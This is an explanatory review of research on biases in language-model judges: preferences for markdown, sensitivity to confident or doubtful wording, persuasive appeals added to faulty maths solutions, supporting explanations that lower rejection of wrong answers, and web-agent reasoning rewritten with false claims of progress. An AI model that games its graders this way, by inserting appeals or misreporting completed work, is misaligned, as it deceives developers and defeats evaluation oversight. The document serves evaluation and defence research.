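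Controlling for length does not correct for formatting, which had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. Soumik showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), in both orders. On the same scale as above, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown may be easier to read, so to test whether people also prefer it, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, but two people are too few to establish what readers prefer.

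It is more worrying when a judge prefers a worse answer for its appearance than when it prefers the tidier of two equally good answers, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik tested five judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark by other researchers, in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. With a plain prompt, the judges failed to choose the better answer in 17% to 34% of the pairs.

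### Words of certainty and doubt

A model can state the same answer flatly, with a phrase such as "I am confident that", or with one such as "I'm not sure, but". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether judges treat the three alike. They took 2,000 answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect, and had GPT-4o insert common phrases of certainty or doubt. Human annotators then checked the edits. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the candidate answer. These are the results for answers written by GPT-4:

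| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain / certain / doubtful | Wrong answers rejected: plain / certain / doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 46.8% / 61.6% / 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 94.4% / 91.8% | 67.9% / 73.7% / 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.9% / 77.4% | 85.3% / 91.1% / 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.7% / 91.4% / 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 82.1% / 83.3% / 88.6% |

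Phrases of certainty didn't help wrong answers, which most judges rejected more often than when the wording was plain. Phrases of doubt had a much larger effect, making most judges stricter towards both correct and wrong answers. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, which became slightly more lenient.

Judges are more likely to choose a wrong answer when only the correct one expresses doubt. Lee and colleagues also had the judges compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction. When both answers were worded plainly, Llama-3-8B chose the correct one 77.0% of the time. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, this fell to 46.8%, below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%.

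Expressions of doubt can even reverse a judge's ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time in their original wording, but only 22.8% of the time after researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who trains a model to admit uncertainty and then scores it with such a judge will penalise the behaviour they trained it to show.

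People showed almost none of this bias. Nine annotators, three for each kind of wording, marked 100 answers. They agreed with the known labels 87.3% of the time for both plain answers and answers worded with certainty, and 87.0% of the time for answers worded with doubt. But they had the reference answer, which makes tone easy to ignore, so the result doesn't show that people resist a confident wrong answer when they have to work out the truth themselves. The judges were sensitive to wording even though they had the reference answer too.

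Some of the inserted phrases may have hurt the answers for reasons other than the certainty or doubt they expressed. One doubtful answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict judge could reasonably treat as a refusal. One certain answer says that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, which is odd English. Such clumsy wording could be why explicit certainty did worse than plain statements.

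Confidence does help in tests that make an answer's whole tone more assertive. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), phrasing one of two answers more assertively shifted the outcome towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under a basic prompt, 8 to 14 points under a structured step-by-step prompt, and at most 2 points under another prompt design. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models assessed job-interview answers with identical technical content but different levels of confidence. Llama 70B rated 7 of 11 confident answers as showing at least a basic understanding, and none of the hedged ones as showing a clear understanding.

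Newer judges are still sensitive to tone. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in both a more confident and a less confident style. They told it to keep the claims, evidence and structure unchanged. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions separately. Confident wording strongly and consistently affected the reviews. Whether the English resembled a native speaker's had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

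Much of this effect may again be a penalty for expressing doubt. The confident versions differ only modestly from the originals, with 3.2 emphatic expressions per 1,000 words instead of 1.9, while the cautious versions have 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words instead of 1.5. The cautious versions also scored lower on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965), though removing the emphatic and hedging expressions raised their score to 0.935. Hedging nearly every claim in a paper makes those claims slightly weaker, so a reviewer who marks the paper down isn't responding only to style.

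### Appeals addressed to the judge

An answer can also include remarks meant to influence the judge directly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested seven kinds of appeal on faulty solutions to maths problems. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to college-level work, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence containing an appeal. These sentences could go with any solution, whereas the explanations Cai and colleagues used supported a particular answer.

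The researchers report detailed results for four main judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Qwen 2.5 models. With six benchmarks, that makes 24 cases for each kind of appeal:

| Appeal | What the added sentence tells the judge | Cases in which the average score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved reasoning like this before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
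| Reciprocity | I took care over this, so please be fair in return | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model built for logic will agree with this | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A maths expert has checked this | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Someone with your expertise will see the logic | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with this | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | I did my best in difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

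Hwang and colleagues average only the cases in which the score rose, which makes every appeal look effective. Across all 24 cases, flattery had almost no effect on average, and claims of majority support and pleas for pity slightly lowered scores. On all six benchmarks, GPT-4o scored solutions 2.6% to 6.5% lower when they claimed majority support.

The largest rise among the four main judges was 8%, when the appeal to consistency lifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Scores from some smaller judges rose much more. A claim of expert approval raised Llama 3.2-1B's average on the same benchmark by 53%, from 3.07 to 4.69. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Appeals raised scores more often with Llama 3.1-70B than with its 8B version, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. In the Qwen 2.5 family, though, the appeal to consistency had a smaller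 effect on the 72B model (3% to 5%) than on the 7B model (5% to 10%).

These solutions scored well even without an appeal, averaging 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5 from GPT-4o and 3.9 to 4.4 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of that credit is legitimate, because the prompt asked for a single score covering clarity and completeness as well as correctness. Some may also reflect solutions that weren't wrong, since the human reviewers checked each solution for coherence but didn't confirm that it contained an error. Even so, the judges' failure to penalise errors raised these scores far more than persuasion did.

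Combining two appeals raised scores more than using one. With Qwen 2.5-14B as judge, appeals to consistency and identity together raised scores by 6% to 11%. Telling this judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals, such as consistency, but not of others, such as identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible, because the judge included the persuasive language in its justification.

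A claimed majority had a much larger effect in the CALM tests than in Hwang and colleagues' tests, reversing 13% to 31% of verdicts beyond chance. One likely reason is that Ye and colleagues put the claim in the judge's instructions, which a judge has good reason to trust, while Hwang and colleagues put it in the solution. A generator normally controls only its own answer, so Hwang and colleagues' set-up is closer to what a persuasive wrong answer can achieve.

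### Rankings and accept-or-reject verdicts

The appeal to consistency added only about 0.1 points to scores out of 5, averaged over the four main judges. That can still decide which answer ranks first, because the gap between the top two answers shrinks, on average, as the number of answers grows. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap is 0.56 points with 2 answers, 0.24 with 16 and 0.18 with 100. A shift of 0.1 is less than a fifth of the average gap with 2 answers, but more than half of it with 100.

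If a judge would otherwise call a tie, any shift toward one answer makes that answer the winner. Hwang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-14B compare pairs of solutions to 100 maths problems and added an appeal to consistency to solution A in each pair. A's share of wins rose from 36% to 42%, while B's fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Nearly all of A's gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%.

Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the CALM tests mainly reversed verdicts that typed decision models were already unsure of, as measured by the probabilities the models returned. Similarly, Ye and colleagues saw more bias on everyday user requests than on maths and science questions, and suggest that this is because answers to everyday requests are closer in quality.

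If a generator added the same boast to all of its answers, best-of-n would still pick the same answer, but the boast would help the generator against a rival on a leaderboard.

A shift in score changes an accept-or-reject verdict only if it moves the answer across the pass mark. If the pass mark is 4, a rise of 0.1 gets a wrong solution accepted if it scored 3.95 but not if it scored 3. However, an average rise of 0.1 could also come from one solution in ten gaining a whole point, which would change many more verdicts.

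Superficial comments can change a large share of verdicts when the judge is already unsure. Moon and colleagues put the comment "correct code" at the top of each program and asked only for a verdict of correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's rejection rate for incorrect Python programs fell from 63.1% to 51.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 80.7% to 65.3%, and Llama 3.1-70B's from 83.5% to 58.1%. All three also accepted more of the correct programs. A comment saying that an expert wrote the code had much less effect, lowering GPT-4o's rejection rate to 60.8% and leaving Llama's unchanged.

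## Explanations and reasoning traces that support a wrong answer

An explanation, unlike flattery or a claim of expert approval, gives a judge a reason to accept one particular answer. It may cite part of a chart, state a fact or include a calculation from which the answer seems to follow. A judge that can't easily find the answer itself may check only whether the steps fit together, which is much easier than checking whether they are true.

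A judge can reasonably give an explanation some weight. If a generator writes a plausible explanation for 90% of its correct answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, seeing one should triple the odds that the answer is correct. If the figure for wrong answers is 85%, the odds should rise by only 6%. Fluent models are probably closer to the second case, so a judge that treats a plausible explanation as strong evidence will accept too many of their wrong answers.

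### The same answer with different explanations

To measure the effect, Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and candidate answer the same and changed only the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures in which models tend to report things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges, given the image but no reference answer, then rated each answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

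The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of text, all by GPT-5.4 mini except the generic one:

- A plain justification explains, after the fact, why the answer is correct.
- A reasoning trace is what the model wrote while answering.
- Deliberate persuasion is the same trace rewritten with one of 41 techniques, such as expert endorsement or time pressure.
- Generic text, a control, describes a careful examination of the image without mentioning anything in it.
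- A mismatched explanation, also a control, is the trace from another question in the same field.

These are the averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns follow from the first two by formulas given below.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
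| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The reasoning trace lowered rejection of wrong answers the most, by 13.8 points, but plain justifications and deliberate persuasion had nearly as large an effect. Even among wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, it accepted 36% to 39% when they came with a supporting explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic text.

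Adding rhetoric did not make the explanations more persuasive. Three language models rated how far each explanation went beyond describing the evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 41 techniques had average ratings between 1.8 and 3.0, and the plain justifications averaged 1.5. Across the techniques, the rank correlation between these ratings and the fall in rejections was 0.00. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The researchers had told the model that wrote the explanations to keep the original evidence and invent no visual details, so the techniques changed how the case was presented without adding to it.

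The controls suggest that an explanation has to support the particular answer to persuade a judge. Generic text made the judges very slightly stricter, and mismatched explanations made all 14 much stricter. Tu and colleagues found something similar with text-only trivia questions. They put four true but irrelevant sentences, on topics such as the boiling point of water, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers accepted fell from 91% to 61% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and from 49% to 18% with GPT-4o. The same sentences lowered acceptance much less when placed at the end of the reasoning. So judges accept fewer answers when the reasoning is incoherent, but this doesn't guard against a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

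Knowing the right answer only partly protects a judge from accepting a wrong one. Cai and colleagues planted wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. The judges rejected 84% of the planted answers when no explanation was attached and about 77% when a persuasive explanation was.

Marking an object in the image can also make judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a separate test with 12 judges and questions about everyday scenes, a plain justification cut the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer cut it further, to 50.3%, although the box shows only where that object is.

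All these judges gave quick verdicts, with any reasoning mode switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason at length.

### Readiness to accept and ability to discriminate

When answers came with a supporting explanation, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. They may have become worse at telling the two apart, or just more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the theory to language models and credits it to Green and Swets (1966). In experiments with people, changing the payoffs for each response changes how readily they report a signal, but not how well they can detect it.

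Suppose that the judge assigns each answer an internal score for how correct it seems. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is $-d'/2$ for wrong answers and $+d'/2$ for correct ones. The distance between the means, $d'$, is the judge's discriminability. The judge accepts any answer that scores above a threshold $c$, called its criterion, so a judge with a lower $c$ accepts answers more readily.

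The share of answers that the judge rejects is the area of each curve below the bar:

$$R_{\text{wrong}} = \Phi\left(c + \tfrac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = \Phi\left(c - \tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. Writing $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$ and solving gives

$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{correct}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{correct}})\right]$$

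Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7% and 12.6%. The judges' threshold for accepting an answer, $c$, fell from −0.46 to −0.84, while their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, $d'$, barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.61.

The distance was small to begin with. Given one correct and one wrong answer, a judge with a $d'$ of 0.54 would find the correct one more convincing only about 65% of the time. Across the table, $d'$ stays between 0.54 and 0.63, while $c$ ranges from −0.88 to 0.38.

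Cai and colleagues computed both measures for each judge and averaged them across judges. With plain justifications, the criterion fell by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50). Discriminability rose by 0.04, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.26. The experiment therefore shows no clear loss of discriminability, but it can't rule out a fairly serious one, of about a quarter of what these judges had.

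Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when a supporting explanation came with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the kind of explanation. Its criterion rose by about 0.12 with supporting explanations and by nearly the same amount with generic text, so the support itself had no visible effect. It also started with the highest discriminability of any judge, about 1.6.

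GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28.1% to between 34% and 39%. Without an explanation, it could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones ($d'$ = 0.17). It improved with any text on the topic or even generic text, perhaps because it then examined the image more closely. On the everyday scenes, its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with a plain justification. The drop is only five answers, but it provides no evidence that Luna is generally resistant. Rejection fell by 4 to 13 points for the other four proprietary judges and by an average of about 20 points for the eight open ones.

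### Why accuracy hides the change

Plain justifications lowered average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but only because about half the answers were correct and the gain on those nearly offset the loss on wrong ones. With the same rejection rates, accuracy would have fallen from 46% to 35% if 90% of the answers had been wrong, and risen from 73% to 82% if 90% had been correct. In the second case, a developer might have concluded that explanations improve the judge.

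In Tu and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B answered 500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and got 30 wrong. When the same model judged the final answers alone, 75% of its verdicts were right, and it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers. When it was also given the reasoning, 95% of its verdicts were right, but it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers.

Signal detection also gives a different picture of the stronger judges in that study. The next table uses their results on 500 trivia questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The researchers report errors as shares of all answers. Here they are shares of the wrong or correct answers, with $d'$ computed from them:

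| Generator | Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

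DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Qwen3-8B's answers more accurately when they saw its reasoning, but neither judge's discriminability rose. Both rejected more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, which raised their accuracy because 77% of the answers were wrong. Tu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors. The judges may well have found real errors in the reasoning, but they also started rejecting many correct answers.

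In the last two rows, unlike in Cai and colleagues' main result, discriminability collapsed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated DeepSeek-V3.1's correct and wrong answers well when they saw only the answers, but poorly when they also saw the reasoning. This result covers one generator on one set of questions, but it shows that an explanation can keep a judge from using knowledge it would otherwise have used, in addition to making the judge more willing to accept answers.

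### Confident wording and false claims of progress

Explanations are longer when the judge evaluates a web agent, a model that operates a browser to carry out tasks such as booking a room. The judge usually sees the agent's actions, a screenshot of each page and the reasoning the agent wrote at each step. For *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning in 800 records of agents working on 659 tasks, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Rewriting the reasoning doesn't change whether the agent completed the task, so a judge that relied on the actions and screenshots would keep its verdict.

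In one record, the task was to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30. The agent clicked on March 31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the run as a failure. The rewritten version kept the wrong click, but its reasoning included the false claim that the agent had selected March 30. Gemini marked this version as a success.

Some rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more reflective. Others added misleading content, such as describing progress that hadn't happened, blaming the website for problems it didn't have, or slightly misstating what the user had asked for.

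A confident style raised the judges' false positive rates by 5 to 10 points, and a reflective style had less effect. False claims of progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-4o accepted 29% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% with the false claims. The instructions for inventing progress also asked for a confident tone, so the additional 15 points or more beyond the effect of a confident style alone come from the content.

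Blaming the website raised the false positive rate of even the more careful judges, from 6.4% to about 14% for o4-mini and from 15.6% to about 23% for Claude Sonnet 4. F1 scores (a combination of precision and true positive rate) didn't predict which judges would be fooled more easily, since all nine scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on the original records.

Misreading the screenshots doesn't fully explain the effect either. When written descriptions replaced the screenshots, false claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with the screenshots. The judges' comments suggest that they often repeated a claim from the reasoning without checking it against the actions, or treated a thorough effort as a completed task.

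(GPT-5 supplied the success labels for 500 of the records. It agreed with a human annotator on all 50 tasks in a check, but the other models' scores on that check imply that only two to four of them were successes. That is enough to show that GPT-5 recognises failures, which matter most for a false positive rate.)

The researchers also let two agents write their own reasoning on 50 tasks. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to use confident language and present problems as minor. The two agents had nearly the same real success rate. The judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and by 22.9 points with GPT-4o.

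Those gaps and the much smaller 5 to 10 points for confident style measure different things. GPT-4o accepts many failed runs even when the reasoning is honest, and the gap in the case study includes those acceptances. Besides changing its tone, the confident agent also played down problems that an honest report would have stressed.

The difference between tone and content also appears in the reverse case, where a judge's criticism misleads a generator. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had models answer science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and then reconsider after a critique. Baseless disapproval lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by about 6 points, while a critique that cited invented studies and statistics lowered it from 89.6% to 68.0%. Whether the invented content was presented in a scholarly or conversational tone made no consistent difference.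 GPT-4o fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after baseless disapproval alone, so invented evidence isn't always necessary for a large drop.

### When more detail makes judges stricter

A detailed account can also have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Each request set several requirements, such as good food at a low price, and each wrong recommendation broke exactly one of them. The judges always saw a customer review that exposed the error. The recommendation came alone, with a short summary of the assistant's work, with a detailed account, or with a detailed account that also claimed the assistant had double-checked the requirement in question.

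The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, even when the account falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement. But they rejected more of the correct recommendations as the account became more detailed, from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one. Discriminability stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the judges became more inclined to reject.

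These figures come from a version in which the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, so the judges couldn't confirm many of the account's claims. When Chen and colleagues added the names, false rejections fell sharply. False rejections still rose with the level of detail for three of the five judges, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but changed little for the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

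The most likely reason these results differ from Cai and colleagues' is that the judges here could check claims more easily. A line of text was enough to decide each case, and the judges' $d'$ was about 2.4 without an account, against 0.54 in the test with images. A longer account gives a judge more claims to doubt if it can check them, but a judge that can't check them has little other evidence to use. The instructions may also have mattered, since they included a warning that the assistant is sometimes wrong and a direction to verify its claims.

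The web-agent records fall in between. They contained the evidence of failure, but a judge had to find it among many steps and screenshots.

### What the remedies cost

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. The table gives averages for ten judges that saw persuasive explanations:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
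| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Without any explanation, the same judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers and 22.5% of correct ones. Even the best instruction recovered only 6 of the 16 percentage points lost, and it raised rejection of correct answers by 3 points. By the formulas above, $d'$ is 0.52 without an added instruction, 0.55 with the conservative one and 0.51 with solving first, so these instructions mostly just made the judges stricter toward all answers again.

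Individual judges differed widely from these averages. The conservative instruction nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that Gemma 3-12B rejected, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but it also raised the share of correct answers the model rejected, from 9.8% to 24.8%. InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when given the instruction.

A sentence in a prompt changes how readily a model gives a certain response more than how well it tells cases apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same for refusals, where system prompts change how readily models refuse more than how well they tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

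Warnings worked better for judges of web agents, possibly because the instruction also told the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots. In *Gaming the Judge*, false claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false positives by 27 points without the warning and 18 points with it. The warning reduced the increase from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, a small open model. Having judges write a rubric of the task's key requirements and check each one also helped some of them, but less consistently than the warning.

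Giving the judge more compute helped somewhat. Taking a majority vote over 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of 4 reduced the relative rise in its false positive rate from 93% to 84% for false claims of progress, and from 23% to 15% for confident style. Voting removes only random errors, so it does little against a false claim that misleads the judge every time. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 helped more, reducing the relative rise for false claims from 36% to 22%. For confident style, the benefit faded at larger token budgets.

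In Cai and colleagues' tests, asking judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't help overall. Six open judges rated wrong answers from 0 to 100, and the average was 55.5 when the answer came without an explanation and 69.6 when it came with a plain justification. When the judges reasoned step by step first, the justification added fewer points, but the average ratings were higher both without it (61.9) and with it (73.4).

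The simplest remedy is to hide the generator's reasoning, but this also removes information that a judge needs to recognise a correct answer. In *Gaming the Judge*, judges that no longer saw the agent's original reasoning accepted fewer of the successful runs, by up to 13 points for o4-mini, probably because a bare list of clicks is hard to interpret. Their precision hardly improved. Across the remedies, judges that resisted manipulation better also tended to accept fewer real successes, so the researchers concluded that the remedies mainly make judges stricter.

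The trade-off is starker in maths, where a bare final answer gives a judge almost nothing to check. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to GSM8K problems. When GPT-4o saw only the final answer, it accepted 66% of the correct answers and 5 of the 22 wrong ones. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted 98% of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Because nearly all the answers were correct, showing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 95%. If the same rates held on a set where 90% of the answers were wrong, showing the reasoning would cut accuracy from 76% to 34%.

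## Whether stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but a judge may catch a smaller share of them. Tu and colleagues' trivia tests suggest this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the generator's reasoning, it accepted far more of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers than of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But the two generators got different questions wrong, which may explain some of the difference.

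In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 generators on the same problems. The generators were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each also served as a generative verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in maths, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers picked eight of those answers for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. The verifiers had no reference answer.

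To compare true negative rates, the researchers kept only the problems that every generator got wrong at least once. For each of these problems, they drew one wrong answer per generator, and they averaged over eight such draws. This way, the errors of strong and weak generators come from the same problems in equal numbers.

The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong maths solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, in all three subject areas. It also held with two other prompts, one of which required the verifier to solve the problem first. A larger verifier (Qwen3-235B) and two reasoning models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode) showed it too.

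True positive rates were mostly above 70% and rose towards 100% as the generators got stronger, so part of the fall in true negative rates may be leniency, like the shift that explanations cause. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct solutions and 98% of Qwen3-32B's, its discriminability $d'$ would fall only from 1.3 to 1.1, while its criterion $c$ would drop from −0.2 to −1.5. That would mean it accepts the stronger generator's solutions more readily. If it accepted 90% of both generators' correct solutions, $d'$ would fall from 1.75 to 0.33, which would mean it has largely lost the ability to tell the stronger generator's right answers from its wrong ones.

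### Contradictions and consistent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators make obvious errors, while strong generators make an early mistake and then reason correctly from it. One of their examples asks for the probability that two people, each picking one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

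Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then included the case that gives an odd sum, got a probability of 1, and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated the correct answer of 13/18, and rejected the solution. GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2 and got 25/36, with no other errors. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd. It had solved the problem when checking Llama-3.1-8B's solution, but nothing in GPT-4o's solution prompted it to do so again.

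To test the explanation on more than a few examples, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. The share of wrong solutions with such errors fell as the generators got stronger.

The test supports only half of the explanation, that strong generators make fewer surface errors. It doesn't show that verifiers reject solutions because of those errors. Testing that would require comparing rejection rates for solutions with and without surface errors from the same generator. If surface errors fully explained the difference, solutions without them would be about equally hard to catch whichever model wrote them. GPT-4.1-mini is also a model judge, and it could overlook more errors in well-written solutions for the same reasons the verifiers do.

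### What filtering adds

The two true negative rates make a large difference to filtering. Suppose a weak generator is right 40% of the time and a strong one 80%. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from either, and it rejects 68% of the weak generator's wrong answers and 17% of the strong one's:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 40% | 80% |
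| Correct and accepted | 36.0% | 72.0% |
| Wrong and accepted | 19.2% | 16.6% |
| Correct after filtering | 65% | 81% |

The last row is the precision, 36/(36 + 19.2) for the weak generator and 72/(72 + 16.6) for the strong one. Filtering raises precision by 25 points for the weak generator but only about 1 for the strong one. If the verifier caught 68% of the strong generator's errors, as it does for the weak one, filtering would raise the strong generator's precision to 92%. Even without that improvement, the strong generator has much higher precision after filtering, so a developer who cares only about quality should use it.

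The verifier's accuracy gives almost no hint of this. It's right about 77% of the weak generator's answers and 75% of the strong one's.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement in the last row "verifier gain", which is precision minus the generator's accuracy. They tested how well it predicts the actual improvement when a generator draws new answers until a verifier accepts one, using 12 models and all 144 pairs of generator and verifier. With up to ten attempts, it predicted the improvement well.

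Zhou and colleagues also found that filtering can narrow the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points ahead of Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o filtered their answers and 2.5 points ahead afterwards. This was one of the larger reductions. Over whole subject areas, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap. Filtering the strongest generators' answers never added more than about 10 points. GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B helped about as much as each other on those answers, because neither caught many of the errors.

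A small generator with a good verifier can therefore be a sensible choice. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time as a generator. Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per answer as a verifier, compared with 482 as a generator.

### Harder problems and wrong answer keys

Zhou and colleagues compare all the generators on the same problems. This largely answers the objection that strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where errors might be difficult for anyone to spot. The ordinary verifiers' true negative rates also showed no clear relationship with problem difficulty, although the two reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems. The design limits the result to problems that even the strongest generator sometimes gets wrong.

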